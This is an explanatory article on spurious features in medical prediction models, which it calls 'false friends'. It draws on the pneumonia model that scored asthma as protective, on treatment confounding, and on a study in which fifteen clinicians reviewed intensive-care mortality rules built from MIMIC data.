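# Spurious features in medical AI and whether clinicians can recognise them: the "false friends" problem

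## What a spurious feature is, and what "false friend" means

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that the patient has a certain disease now or will, for example, relapse or die later. Some models are simple enough to work out on paper. One example is the Framingham score, which estimates a person's risk of heart disease. Family doctors use versions of it to decide who should take drugs for cholesterol or blood pressure. Other models are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers, that take in a whole X-ray image. Developers build nearly all modern models from the records of past patients.

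Those records reflect patients' illnesses, but also how a hospital works, such as which machine took an image, who ordered a blood test, and what treatment the patient was already getting. A model can predict well from either kind of information. A feature is any information the model uses, whether a recorded variable or a pattern it has learned to find in an image. A *spurious* feature predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that may not hold where doctors will use the model. Clinicians can sometimes catch such features because they know how the data were produced. But some spurious features seem medically sound, so clinicians' knowledge can lead them to trust a model they should doubt.

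### How developers fit and test a model

*Prognosis and prognostic research*, by Moons, Royston and colleagues, divides work on a prediction model into three phases: developing the model, validating it in new patients, and studying whether using it improves doctors' decisions and patients' health. In the first phase, the developers take past patients whose outcomes they know, choose candidate features, and let an algorithm set a weight for each. The algorithm makes predictions, compares them with what happened, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. Machine-learning researchers call this empirical risk minimisation. No step takes into account why a feature is associated with the outcome. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, by Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), points out that the procedure does not distinguish a clue to the patient's condition from a conclusion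 a clinician had already reached and recorded.

A model that is flexible enough can also memorise the patients it was trained on, which statisticians call overfitting. To catch this, developers hold some patients back, usually a random share, and test the finished model on them. A model that has only memorised will do badly on these new patients. But a random split gives both groups the same wards, machines and staff habits, so a spurious link between a feature and the outcome in the training data will also appear in the test data. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, list random splits among the reasons why a model's reliance on spurious features goes unnoticed.

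Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold the developers set for a flag. The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on that threshold, is the chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A doctor with a flagged patient wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who are ill. None of the other three scores gives this share, and Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, want papers to report it alongside them.

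### An invented example: the portable X-ray machine

In an invented example, hospital A has X-rayed 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. Staff take a portable machine to the bedside of patients who are too sick to go to the X-ray department, so they used it for 80% of the patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. A model trained on these films could learn to predict pneumonia whenever the portable machine was used. Hospital B has the same number of patients with pneumonia, but its staff use the portable machine for half of all patients, perhaps because the X-ray department is at the far end of the site.

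| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with a portable film | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Healthy patients with a portable film | 90 of 900 | 450 of 900 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 90% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 80 of 170 (47%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

The rule's AUROC at hospital A is 0.85. This is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. In 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of pairs, the ill patient has a portable film and the healthy one does not, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 26% of pairs, both patients have the same kind of film, which adds half of 0.26, or 0.13. At hospital B, the same calculation gives 0.25 plus half of 0.5, or 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A flag there carries no information, because 10% of flagged patients are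 ill, the same proportion as among all patients.

Suppose there is also a sound feature, a shadow on the lung that appears in 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy at both hospitals because the disease produces it. On held-back patients from hospital A, the shadow rule and the portable rule would get identical scores, so nobody could tell them apart by their scores. The developers would have no reason to choose between them, since a model that uses both does better there than either alone. If the two features are independent of each other among the ill and among the healthy, the combined model reaches an AUROC of 0.94 at hospital A. At hospital B it drops to 0.76, below the 0.85 that the shadow alone achieves at both hospitals.

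Most people propose external validation as the remedy, which means testing a finished model on patients from a different place or period than those its developers used. Moons and colleagues argue that a prediction model should not be used in practice until it has at least been validated in new individuals. External validation was long rare in imaging. A systematic review cited by Kelly and colleagues found it in only 6% of 516 studies. The reversal in the example also appears in real data when researchers test models in a second setting. MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes work in which the most accurate models in one setting were wrong on a large percentage of examples in another.

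However, external validation exposes the portable rule only if the second hospital uses its machine differently from A. At a third hospital with the same habits as A, the rule would score 0.85 again, and a developer could truthfully report that the model had passed external validation.

### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning is when a model relies on an easy spurious feature instead of the signs of disease it was supposed to learn. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated it with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures with the same layout very well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the stars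 and moons, because it had learned their positions rather than their shapes. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars). A test on similar pictures can't show which rule the network learned. Most people would say that shape is the intended rule, but nothing in the training pictures indicates this.

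A model's reliance on spurious features is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small changes in its handler's posture and expression.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) collects several explanations for why a model takes a shortcut when the real signs of disease are also in the data. Training tends to favour whatever is easier to learn, and it also favours a spurious feature when the relevant one is noisier. The relevant feature seems likely to be noisier in many medical cases. Early pneumonia, for example, may be a faint haze on which two radiologists disagree, whereas whether a film came from a portable machine is a clear yes or no. More data does not obviously help, since, as Geirhos and colleagues note,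 even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

Removing a known shortcut does not always help. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which researchers trained a model to "predict" from knee X-rays whether people drink beer, which knees do not show. They found that the algorithm could also learn the year an X-ray was taken, and that when they kept it from learning one such element, it learned another it had previously ignored. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed the literature from 2010 to 2024 in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it.

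### Predictors that are not causes

Statisticians use "spurious" more strictly, for a correlation in which neither variable causes the other. The correlation may be a coincidence, or it may come from a confounder, a factor linked to both variables that creates or distorts the association between them. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word differently. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% used the word in a causal sense. The more common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it fails to hold on new data (44%), that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it could do harm (28%) and that a human would not use it (18%).

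Medicine has good reason to avoid the strict meaning too, because it would class some of medicine's most useful predictors as spurious. The Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition, includes skin colour, although blue skin does not itself harm a baby. Tumour markers, substances that doctors measure to follow a cancer, predict whether it will progress or return without causing it to do so. Moons and colleagues explain that each of these predictors is a proxy, standing in for a causal factor that is harder to measure. They write that "not every predictor is a cause", and that a model for prognosis need not be limited to causes.

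Bell and Wang give an example from outside medicine. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and how bright the night is, so it is a confounder of the two. Brightness does not move the sea, but someone who predicted tides from it might still do reasonably well, because the mechanism behind the correlation is stable.

Causes still matter when conditions change. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference? (2023)* includes a simulated case in which one model predicted lung cancer from every available feature and another kept to a causal structure. The model with every feature predicted slightly better on data from a second observational study, much like the first. The causal model predicted better on data from a simulated randomised trial, where the experimenters' control had changed the conditions. Keeping every non-causal predictor can therefore make a model slightly more accurate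 while conditions stay similar, but less accurate when they change.

We should therefore ask whether a feature's association with the outcome will hold in the intended use. Bell and Wang object that researchers who want a correlation to hold in general rarely specify where, and that no correlation holds everywhere, so the demand, taken literally, would make every correlation spurious. The answer must name the patients, the hospital and the moment in their care. The portable rule would keep working at hospital A for as long as staff there kept their habits, and it might be a fair feature to use if A only wanted to forecast how many beds it will need next week. But if A wanted to find pneumonia that nobody had suspected yet, the rule would be useless even there, because somebody must already have judged the patient very sick before anyone brought the machine to the bedside.

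### Where spurious features come from

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates associations that exist in the world at large, but that developers didn't want the model to use, from those that exist only because of how the data were collected. For clinical data, it helps to classify these associations more finely by their source. These categories can overlap. For example, a portable X-ray reflects both the equipment and a clinician's decision to use it.

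Some spurious features arise by chance. *Statistical challenges in the development and evaluation of marker-based clinical tests* calculates that if researchers test one marker in four separate groups of patients, accepting a 5% risk of a false finding each time, the risk of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. With twenty tests it would be 64%. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Health Care Applications* warns of the same problem when a dataset has too few patients for its number of variables. Chance is the easiest source to deal with, because a coincidence among the training patients is unlikely to recur among those held back, so testing the model on the held-back patients will usually expose it.

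Some spurious features are artefacts, which are traces of how someone collected or recorded the data, such as a ruler in a photograph of a mole or a default value that software put into an empty field. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* contrasts visible artefacts, such as the ink that surgeons draw on skin, with hidden variables, such as the date on which a laboratory prepared a slide.

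Traces of treatment are more misleading, because treatment changes the outcome the model is predicting. If doctors treat one group of patients early and aggressively, that group may do well, and a model will learn that its members are at low risk. This is how a pneumonia model came to score asthma as protective. Conversely, a strong drug given to the sickest patients can look dangerous because more of those patients die. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, and because of it Moons and colleagues advise caution about using treatments as predictors unless the data come from a randomised trial.

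A model can also rely on what clinicians do before any treatment starts, such as ordering a test, asking a specialist to come or checking on a patient every hour. Yang and colleagues distinguish this from data leakage, the familiar error in which a model receives information from after the moment of prediction, such as a discharge code. An order for a blood test is already in the record when the model runs, so checking the timestamps will not reveal a problem. But somebody ordered the test because they were worried, so a model that relies on the order may add little to what that person already suspected. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models with only administrative data and records of staff activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, came close to published results for models with the full record.

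A similar difficulty arises when a predictor depends on a specialist's interpretation of a scan. Moons and colleagues warn that the study may then measure how well the specialist predicts.

The last source is the hospital and its equipment. If one hospital admits sicker patients than another, anything that identifies the hospital will predict illness. Kelly and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that used the make of the scanner and a pneumonia model that associated the disease with portable machines, so the invented example above is plausible.

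### False friends

In language teaching, a "false friend" is a foreign word that looks familiar but means something else. The German word *Gift*, for example, looks like the English word "gift" but means "poison". The expression goes back to a 1928 French book on misleading English vocabulary.

This mistake can cause serious harm in a hospital. Van Kempen (2007), in *Legal Risks of Ineffective Communication*, describes an 18-year-old who arrived unconscious at an emergency department, where his mother and girlfriend used the Spanish word *intoxicado*. They meant that he was nauseated, but the staff, none of whom spoke Spanish, took it to mean "intoxicated" and treated him for a drug overdose for nearly three days. A neurological test then showed two blood clots in his brain from a ruptured artery, and he was left quadriplegic. The staff would probably have looked for an interpreter if the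 word had meant nothing to them, but "intoxicated" fitted an unconscious teenager, so there seemed to be no need to check.

As a working term for prediction models, a false friend is a spurious feature that looks medically sensible, so the clinician and the model rely on the same variable for different reasons. For example, a model for severe infection might come with an explanation, a list of weighted variables meant to show what a prediction was based on. If lactate is at the top, a doctor will approve, because lactate rises in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and a high level is a bad sign. But most of its weight might come from the fact that someone ordered a lactate test, whatever the result. The doctor would then mistake a sign that the test was ordered for a sign that the level was high.

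Some spurious features look absurd at once. *Deceptiveness of internet data for disease surveillance (2017)* considers a model that estimates flu levels from internet activity related to basketball. The model can be accurate because flu and basketball activity both follow the time of year, which is the confounder. The paper calls such features "deceptive", but this one would hardly deceive a doctor for long. Nobody believes that basketball causes or reveals influenza, so anyone who saw it on the list of features would ask how it got there and could easily find the answer. The lactate order has the same defect but does not lead people to ask why it is on the list.

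A feature that looks odd is not necessarily spurious. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine we may want a model to outperform humans, so agreement with human habits is the wrong standard. Kelly and colleagues give several examples of AI drawing new information from existing data, including models that can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. A reviewer who removed every unfamiliar feature would lose findings like this and still keep the lactate order, which is familiar but spurious.

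## The pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to identify patients with pneumonia who could safely recover at home. Treatment in hospital cost 18 to 28 times as much on average as treatment outside it, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). The researchers wanted a model that doctors could consult when they were unsure whether to admit someone, ideally one simple enough to work out on paper.

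*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used data from 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died in hospital. Medical experts picked 46 variables, such as age, blood pressure, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. All eight did about equally well. Among the 30% of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

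One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that searches the records for rules such as "if the systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that the project's doctors would accept a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low risk. With suitable settings, the rules met this target. They labelled 1,521 test patients as low risk, and 15 of those patients had died.

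The project later became well known because its program had learned, from one of the pneumonia datasets, that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Neither of these 1990s papers mentions this rule. The account comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the project.

The rule looked absurd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it reflected a real pattern in the records. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than among pneumonia patients in general. In a later talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Doctors may also have admitted asthmatic patients with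 milder pneumonia than they would have admitted in others, which would make asthma look safe in data containing only inpatients. Caruana and colleagues give no figures that would separate these explanations. The difference matters because a patient who is sent home keeps the benefit of having come in early but loses the benefit of intensive care.

The team decided against using the neural network on patients, although it was the most accurate model. On one dataset it had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up a weighted score. On the 14,199 patients its lead was only about 0.02. The team could not inspect the rules the network had learned, but they assumed that it had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to fix this fault, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients. But they worried that it might have learned other dangerous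 patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example, since doctors may also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

### A model that doctors can read

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model. It has this form:

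log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + ...

The odds are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Each f is a function of one variable, so it can be drawn as a curve, with the patient's value on the horizontal axis and the points that value adds to the score on the vertical axis. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The algorithm built each curve out of many small decision trees, so the curve could bend or jump to fit the data. The researchers fitted the model 100 times to random resamples of the patients and drew a band around each curve to show how much it varied.

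A doctor can follow each step of the model's sum. It starts with a constant of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. The age curve adds 0.35 at age 86 and subtracts 0.27 below 50. With no other contributions, an 86-year-old scores −1.85, or a 14% risk, and a 40-year-old scores −2.47, or 8%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point, which would raise a 10% risk to at least 23%.

The researchers also let the model include pairs of variables, each shown as a coloured map rather than a curve. Ten of the 1,035 possible pairs proved useful. These included age and cancer, with cancer adding the most risk in the youngest patients.

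| Model, tested on 4,352 patients | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees averaged) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (trees added one after another) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 |

The readable models therefore lost nothing in accuracy here, though all five scores are close together.

The asthma curve sloped downwards, as in the 1990s. So did the curves for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since such patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care. Other curves showed how the hospitals' data had been coded. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database used 0 for both normal and unmeasured values, and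 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0.

Doctors can edit such a model without retraining it. They can set the asthma curve to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the score, or redraw it so that asthma adds points. The algorithm centres every curve on an average of zero, so removing one does not raise or lower the predictions overall. But doctors can't work out from the records how many points asthma should add, because that depends on what happens to asthmatic patients without intensive care. The usual test can't confirm the repair either, because the patients held back for testing came from the same hospitals, where asthma was associated with survival. A correct repair would therefore probably lower the AUROC slightly.

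### Who died, and who would have died at home

An invented example shows how treatment can reverse an association. A hospital admits 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 100 of whom have asthma. It sends everyone with asthma to intensive care, which prevents five out of six deaths, and everyone else to an ordinary ward, which prevents one in three.

| | Asthma (100 patients) | No asthma (900 patients) |
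|---|---|---|
| Would die if sent home | 30 (30%) | 135 (15%) |
| Deaths prevented in hospital | 25 | 45 |
| Died, according to the records | 5 (5%) | 90 (10%) |

Asthma doubles the risk of death for patients sent home, but it is associated with half the risk in the records. A model trained on these records would subtract about 0.75 points for asthma, whereas a model for deciding whom to send home should add about 0.89. Training on more patients would not help, because the recorded death rates of 5% and 10% are already correct. Those rates reflect the care patients received, while the doctor needs to know who would die if sent home. The model would still suit someone who needs to know the risk under the care given, and Caruana says in his talk that the real pneumonia model is a good one for health insurers.

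The original team had seen the general problem. In their 1997 paper, Cooper and colleagues stated that using the models for admission decisions requires assuming that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They had no better data, and they considered it unethical to send patients home at random to find out. The asthma rule was a case in which this assumption failed.

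*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls the number that most models produce the risk "under current care". A person's risk under current care may be low because people like them were treated. The paper shows that the obvious remedies fail, including adding the treatment to the model as a feature and switching it off to estimate the risk without it. PREDICT, a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke, includes blood-pressure medication as a feature. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, it gives a five-year risk of 15%. Changing only the medication entry to "no medication" lowers the predicted risk to 11%, but stopping the tablets would not make her safer. People who take them tend to have had high blood pressure for years, and the model has no variable for that history.

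Another remedy is to train the model only on untreated patients, but for pneumonia these would be the patients whom doctors had sent home because they looked well.

The doctor needs an estimate of the patient's risk with and without a specific treatment, which is called prediction under interventions. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers first specify the decision, when doctors make it and the options they have. Developers then need data on patients who received each option, including why doctors chose it, so that they can compare patients who were alike at the time of the decision. The estimate holds only if developers have recorded every important factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which they cannot prove from data.

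Even this might not have fixed the pneumonia model. If doctors admitted nearly every patient with asthma, the data would include hardly any who were treated at home, and a statistical adjustment cannot make up for their absence. The project did later use a dataset of 2,287 patients that included people treated at home. Cooper and colleagues (2005) used it to predict a wider set of "dire outcomes", which covered death, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure or shock. With this outcome, a patient whom intensive care had saved from respiratory failure would no longer count as a success, but a patient whom doctors had sent there as a precaution, and who never deteriorated, still would.

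### Harm that does not lower the score

Suppose the invented hospital adopts its model and sends the 100 asthmatic patients home. Thirty of them die instead of five. Asthma alone is a weak predictor, so its AUROC in the old records was only 0.53. It now drops to 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Anyone monitoring the model would see the problem, but only after 25 additional deaths.

Monitoring can also fail completely. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with a good outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better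 to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the people it helped.

In an invented example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast tumours survive six months, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. If doctors withhold radiotherapy from the patients with fast tumours because the model predicts they will do badly, only 20 of them survive, while 60 of the other group still do. Twenty more people die, but the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more in survival.

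Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen more generally. They consider a model with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment never hurts either group, and doctors reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUROC always stays the same or rises. Whether patients are better or worse off depends on whom the hospital treated before. A model that helps patients can also lose accuracy. If doctors treat the people at high risk and the treatment works, those people no longer have the bad outcome the model predicted. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC might then withdraw a useful model.

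Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the share of patients who have the outcome, also doesn't show whether a model helped or harmed patients. In the radiotherapy example, the model would be poorly calibrated after its introduction, since it predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% survived. But it would also have lost calibration if it had helped patients. The paper proves that, in the same simple setting, a model stays calibrated after its introduction only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where the treatment had no effect.

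Real hospitals have more features and more varied treatment habits than the proofs assume, so the proofs don't show how often such harm occurs. But they do show that a good AUROC after a model's introduction is no evidence of safety. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. The 1997 pneumonia paper had already suggested such a trial.

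### Would anyone have noticed a plausible error?

People usually take the asthma story as an argument for readable models that experts check before use, and Caruana does too. The argument is reasonable but limited, because the team caught the fault under favourable conditions. They happened to include a rule learner among the methods they compared, and it produced a rule that contradicted something every doctor knows.

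The contradiction depended on how well the treatment worked. If intensive care in the invented hospital had prevented only half of the deaths, 15% of the asthmatic patients would have died, against 10% of the others. The asthma curve would then have sloped upwards, as a doctor would expect, and nobody would have objected. But asthma would have added only 0.46 points instead of the 0.89 needed, and the model would have estimated asthmatic patients' risk at half of what they faced at home. The error would have had the same cause as before, but asthma would now be a false friend, because doctors are good at judging whether a feature should raise or lower the risk, but few could say from experience whether it should add half a point or a whole one.

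The real model has curves that might be wrong in this way. The risk of death jumps at about age 86, which seems plausible because pneumonia often kills old people. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, consciously or not, and that this may raise these patients' death rate. They also allow that the jump may be an accident of the model. If less vigorous treatment does cause the jump, a hospital that used the model to ration intensive care would withhold treatment because earlier doctors had done so.

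The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, looks just as sensible. High values raise the predicted risk, and a value of 0 lowers it. But a value of 0 includes patients who never had the test, and Caruana and colleagues think that doctors tend not to order it for people who appear healthy. Part of the curve may therefore reflect a doctor's impression of the patient.

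QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, may have no odd curve to find. It predicts the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, but van Geloven and colleagues point out that its developers ignored statins that patients started during those years. Some people may have a low predicted risk because similar people went on to take the drug. A doctor could approve every feature in the model and still misread the result as the risk without statins.

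Larger models are also harder to read. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, for readmission to hospital within 30 days, which had more than 4,000 terms. They explained its predictions for three patients using only the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) gives a qualified defence of readable models in medicine, and argues that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well on new patients. The pneumonia case supports the claim that transparency is not sufficient, since the logistic regression model was readable and had also wrongly learned that asthma lowered risk.

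### Why deleting asthma may not help

In his talk, Caruana tells developers to keep "potentially offending features" in the model, although dropping the asthma variable and retraining seems to be the simplest repair. The 2015 paper explains part of the reason. When developers remove a feature and retrain, the curves for related features change because the algorithm uses them to compensate. Without the asthma variable, wheezing and chronic lung disease could each take over some of its effect.

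The pneumonia data contained an even more direct substitute. One of the 46 variables listed in the 1997 paper was a count of how many of ten conditions the patient had, including asthma. The other nine conditions also had their own variables. If a patient had diabetes and cancer, none of the other seven, and a count of three, the third condition had to be asthma. An additive model could use this just by subtracting some points for each condition in the count and adding the same number back for each of the nine conditions listed separately. The points would cancel out for everything except asthma. The retrained model could then make exactly the same predictions as before, with the fault spread over ten curves, none labelled "asthma".

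Setting the asthma curve to zero after training is safer because it leaves the other curves unchanged, but those curves keep whatever part of the asthma effect they had already picked up. If the variable stays in the model, doctors can at least see the fault and add points for asthma to offset what the other curves subtract.

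## The intensive-care model checked by fifteen clinicians

The doctors on the pneumonia project caught the asthma fault because one program happened to produce a rule that contradicted what they knew. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) describes a systematic way to look for such faults. The team trained a model to predict death in intensive care, asked 15 clinicians how risky each of the model's patient groups looked, and compared their answers with the recorded deaths. They investigated the largest differences and traced some to two faults in the data. One was a false friend, a measure of blood oxygen that the model and the clinicians both relied on most, but for different reasons.

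### From 24,508 patients to 126 rules

The data came from MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive-care patients treated at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2008. The team used 24,508 cases and 17 variables that are also used in common intensive-care scores. The variables included age, heart rate, blood pressure, several blood tests, a coma score, the type of admission and three serious diseases. For measurements that change, the team took the worst value from the first 24 hours.

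They built the model with a method called RuleFit. It begins with gradient boosting, which grows small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Every path through a tree then becomes a rule, such as "older than 75, systolic blood pressure below 80 and coma score below 10". A patient either meets all the conditions or does not, so each rule becomes a yes-or-no variable r, and the model adds up the rules' weights:

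log-odds of death = constant + c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + ...

A technique called the lasso sets the weights c by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes most of them to exactly zero. Of about 2,000 rules, 126 kept a nonzero weight, and each of these rules used three to five variables. On held-back patients, the average of the model's sensitivity and specificity was 74.4%. A random forest, which an earlier study had found to be the best of many methods on this database, reached 67.3%.

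The rules also made it practical to consult clinicians, who could judge 126 groups instead of 24,508 individual patients.

### How the clinicians rated the rules

The raters were 15 hospital doctors and intensive-care clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who were each paid $100. A website showed them one rule at a time in random order. One line gave the typical value and range of each variable among patients who met the rule, and the line below gave the same figures for all patients. The clinicians rated how belonging to the group affects the risk of death, on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". They took 41 minutes on average to rate all 126 rules.

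The clinicians did not see how many patients in each group had died. This matters because someone who already knows that a group did well can usually think of a medical reason for it.

The team averaged the 15 answers for each rule and ranked the groups from safest to most dangerous. They then ranked the groups again by observed mortality and subtracted one rank from the other. A group ranked 100th by the clinicians and 57th by observed mortality has a gap of 43 places.

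In the pneumonia case, doctors could tell that asthma should raise the risk but could hardly say by how much. Ranking partly solves this problem because the clinicians didn't have to name a percentage. Comparing the two rankings can reveal errors of size as well as direction, since a group can be riskier than average in both and still be 40 places higher in one than in the other.

The two rankings mostly agreed. When the team split the rules into five equal sets by the clinicians' ratings, observed mortality rose from each set to the next. They then examined the 12 rules with the largest gaps, six in each direction. Some rules will always have the largest gaps, even in a faultless database, so a large gap is only a reason to investigate. The team traced three of the 12 gaps to faults in the data. They attributed the other nine to clinicians misjudging the risk, although some of these attributions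 look doubtful.

### Patients with a breathing tube and the coma score

The Glasgow Coma Scale rates how a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves, and a very low score means deep unconsciousness. One of the 12 rules picked out patients with very low scores whose other values were fairly good. The clinicians ranked this group 43 places higher in risk than it ranked by recorded deaths.

The explanation was how the database coded intubated patients, who have a tube in the windpipe connected to a ventilator. Staff cannot properly assess these patients' responsiveness, and the database gave them all the lowest possible score, as its maintainers confirmed when the team asked. A patient sedated after an operation could therefore have the same score as one with a severe brain injury.

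The 17 variables did not include intubation, so the team reconstructed it from MIMIC-III, a later release of the database. Of the 6,493 intubated patients, 19% died, compared with 28% of the 1,236 patients who had a score below 8 and no tube. Combined mortality was about 20%, because intubated patients outnumbered the others five to one. A model given only the score would therefore predict roughly a 20% risk of death for a truly comatose patient, instead of 28%.

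The clinicians did not spot the coding habit because nothing on their screens indicated it. They interpreted the score in the ordinary way, and the comparison showed that this interpretation did not fit the data. Gennatas and colleagues found that the literature had largely ignored the problem, although Google Scholar listed more than 10,000 citations of the MIMIC database by the end of 2018. The database's maintainers had mentioned it briefly when explaining how to calculate a different score.

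### The blood-oxygen ratio

Doctors assess how well the lungs work by dividing the oxygen pressure in a patient's arteries by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. Someone with a pressure of 95 mmHg who breathes ordinary air, which is 21% oxygen, has a ratio of about 450. A low ratio means the lungs are passing too little oxygen into the blood.

The ratio was missing for 54% of patients in MIMIC-II. The team filled in, or imputed, the missing values with the mean of the recorded ones, 332.6. Using the mean is perhaps the most common form of imputation.

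Two of the 12 disputed rules selected patients with a high ratio, above 342.31 in one rule and above 336.67 in the other. The clinicians rated these groups as fairly safe, because a high ratio is a good sign, but more of the patients had died than the clinicians expected. Both thresholds lie just above the filled-in value of 332.6, so the rules excluded everyone with that value and kept only patients whose ratio had been measured and was good.

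Staff had mostly measured it in patients on ventilators. About 60% of the patients with a recorded ratio had a breathing tube, against about 6% of those without one. Among patients with a ratio above 336.67, mortality differed sharply between the two groups:

| Patients with a ratio above 336.67 | Approximate share | Mortality |
|---|---|---|
| No breathing tube | 40% | 4.6% |
| Breathing tube | 60% | 13% |
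| All | 100% | about 10% |

The last figure is 0.4 × 4.6% plus 0.6 × 13%, or 9.6%. The clinicians' ratings fitted the patients without a breathing tube because the clinicians pictured people whose lungs worked well, but most of the group were on ventilators.

The team trained a model on MIMIC-III to predict intubation from the other variables, and it was right for 97% of patients. Intubation therefore still affected the intensive-care model's predictions, even though it had been left out of the database.

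The clinicians' ratings were only partly responsible for this discovery. Gennatas and colleagues acknowledge that Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan had already told them that the missing ratios were not random, and that filling them in with the mean could distort predictions near that value.

### The same variable for different reasons

The team also compared which variables most influenced the model's predictions and the clinicians' ratings. They trained one random forest to predict deaths and another to predict the clinicians' ratings, then measured how much each forest relied on each variable. The oxygen ratio ranked first in both, but it served as a proxy for intubation in the forest that predicted deaths, while the clinicians were thinking of how the lungs work.

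The rules showed which values raised the risk and which patients had them. A list of the model's most important variables would have shown neither, yet it would have been reassuring, because the clinicians would have chosen the same top variable. The clinicians also had to commit to a judgement before anyone compared it with the deaths.

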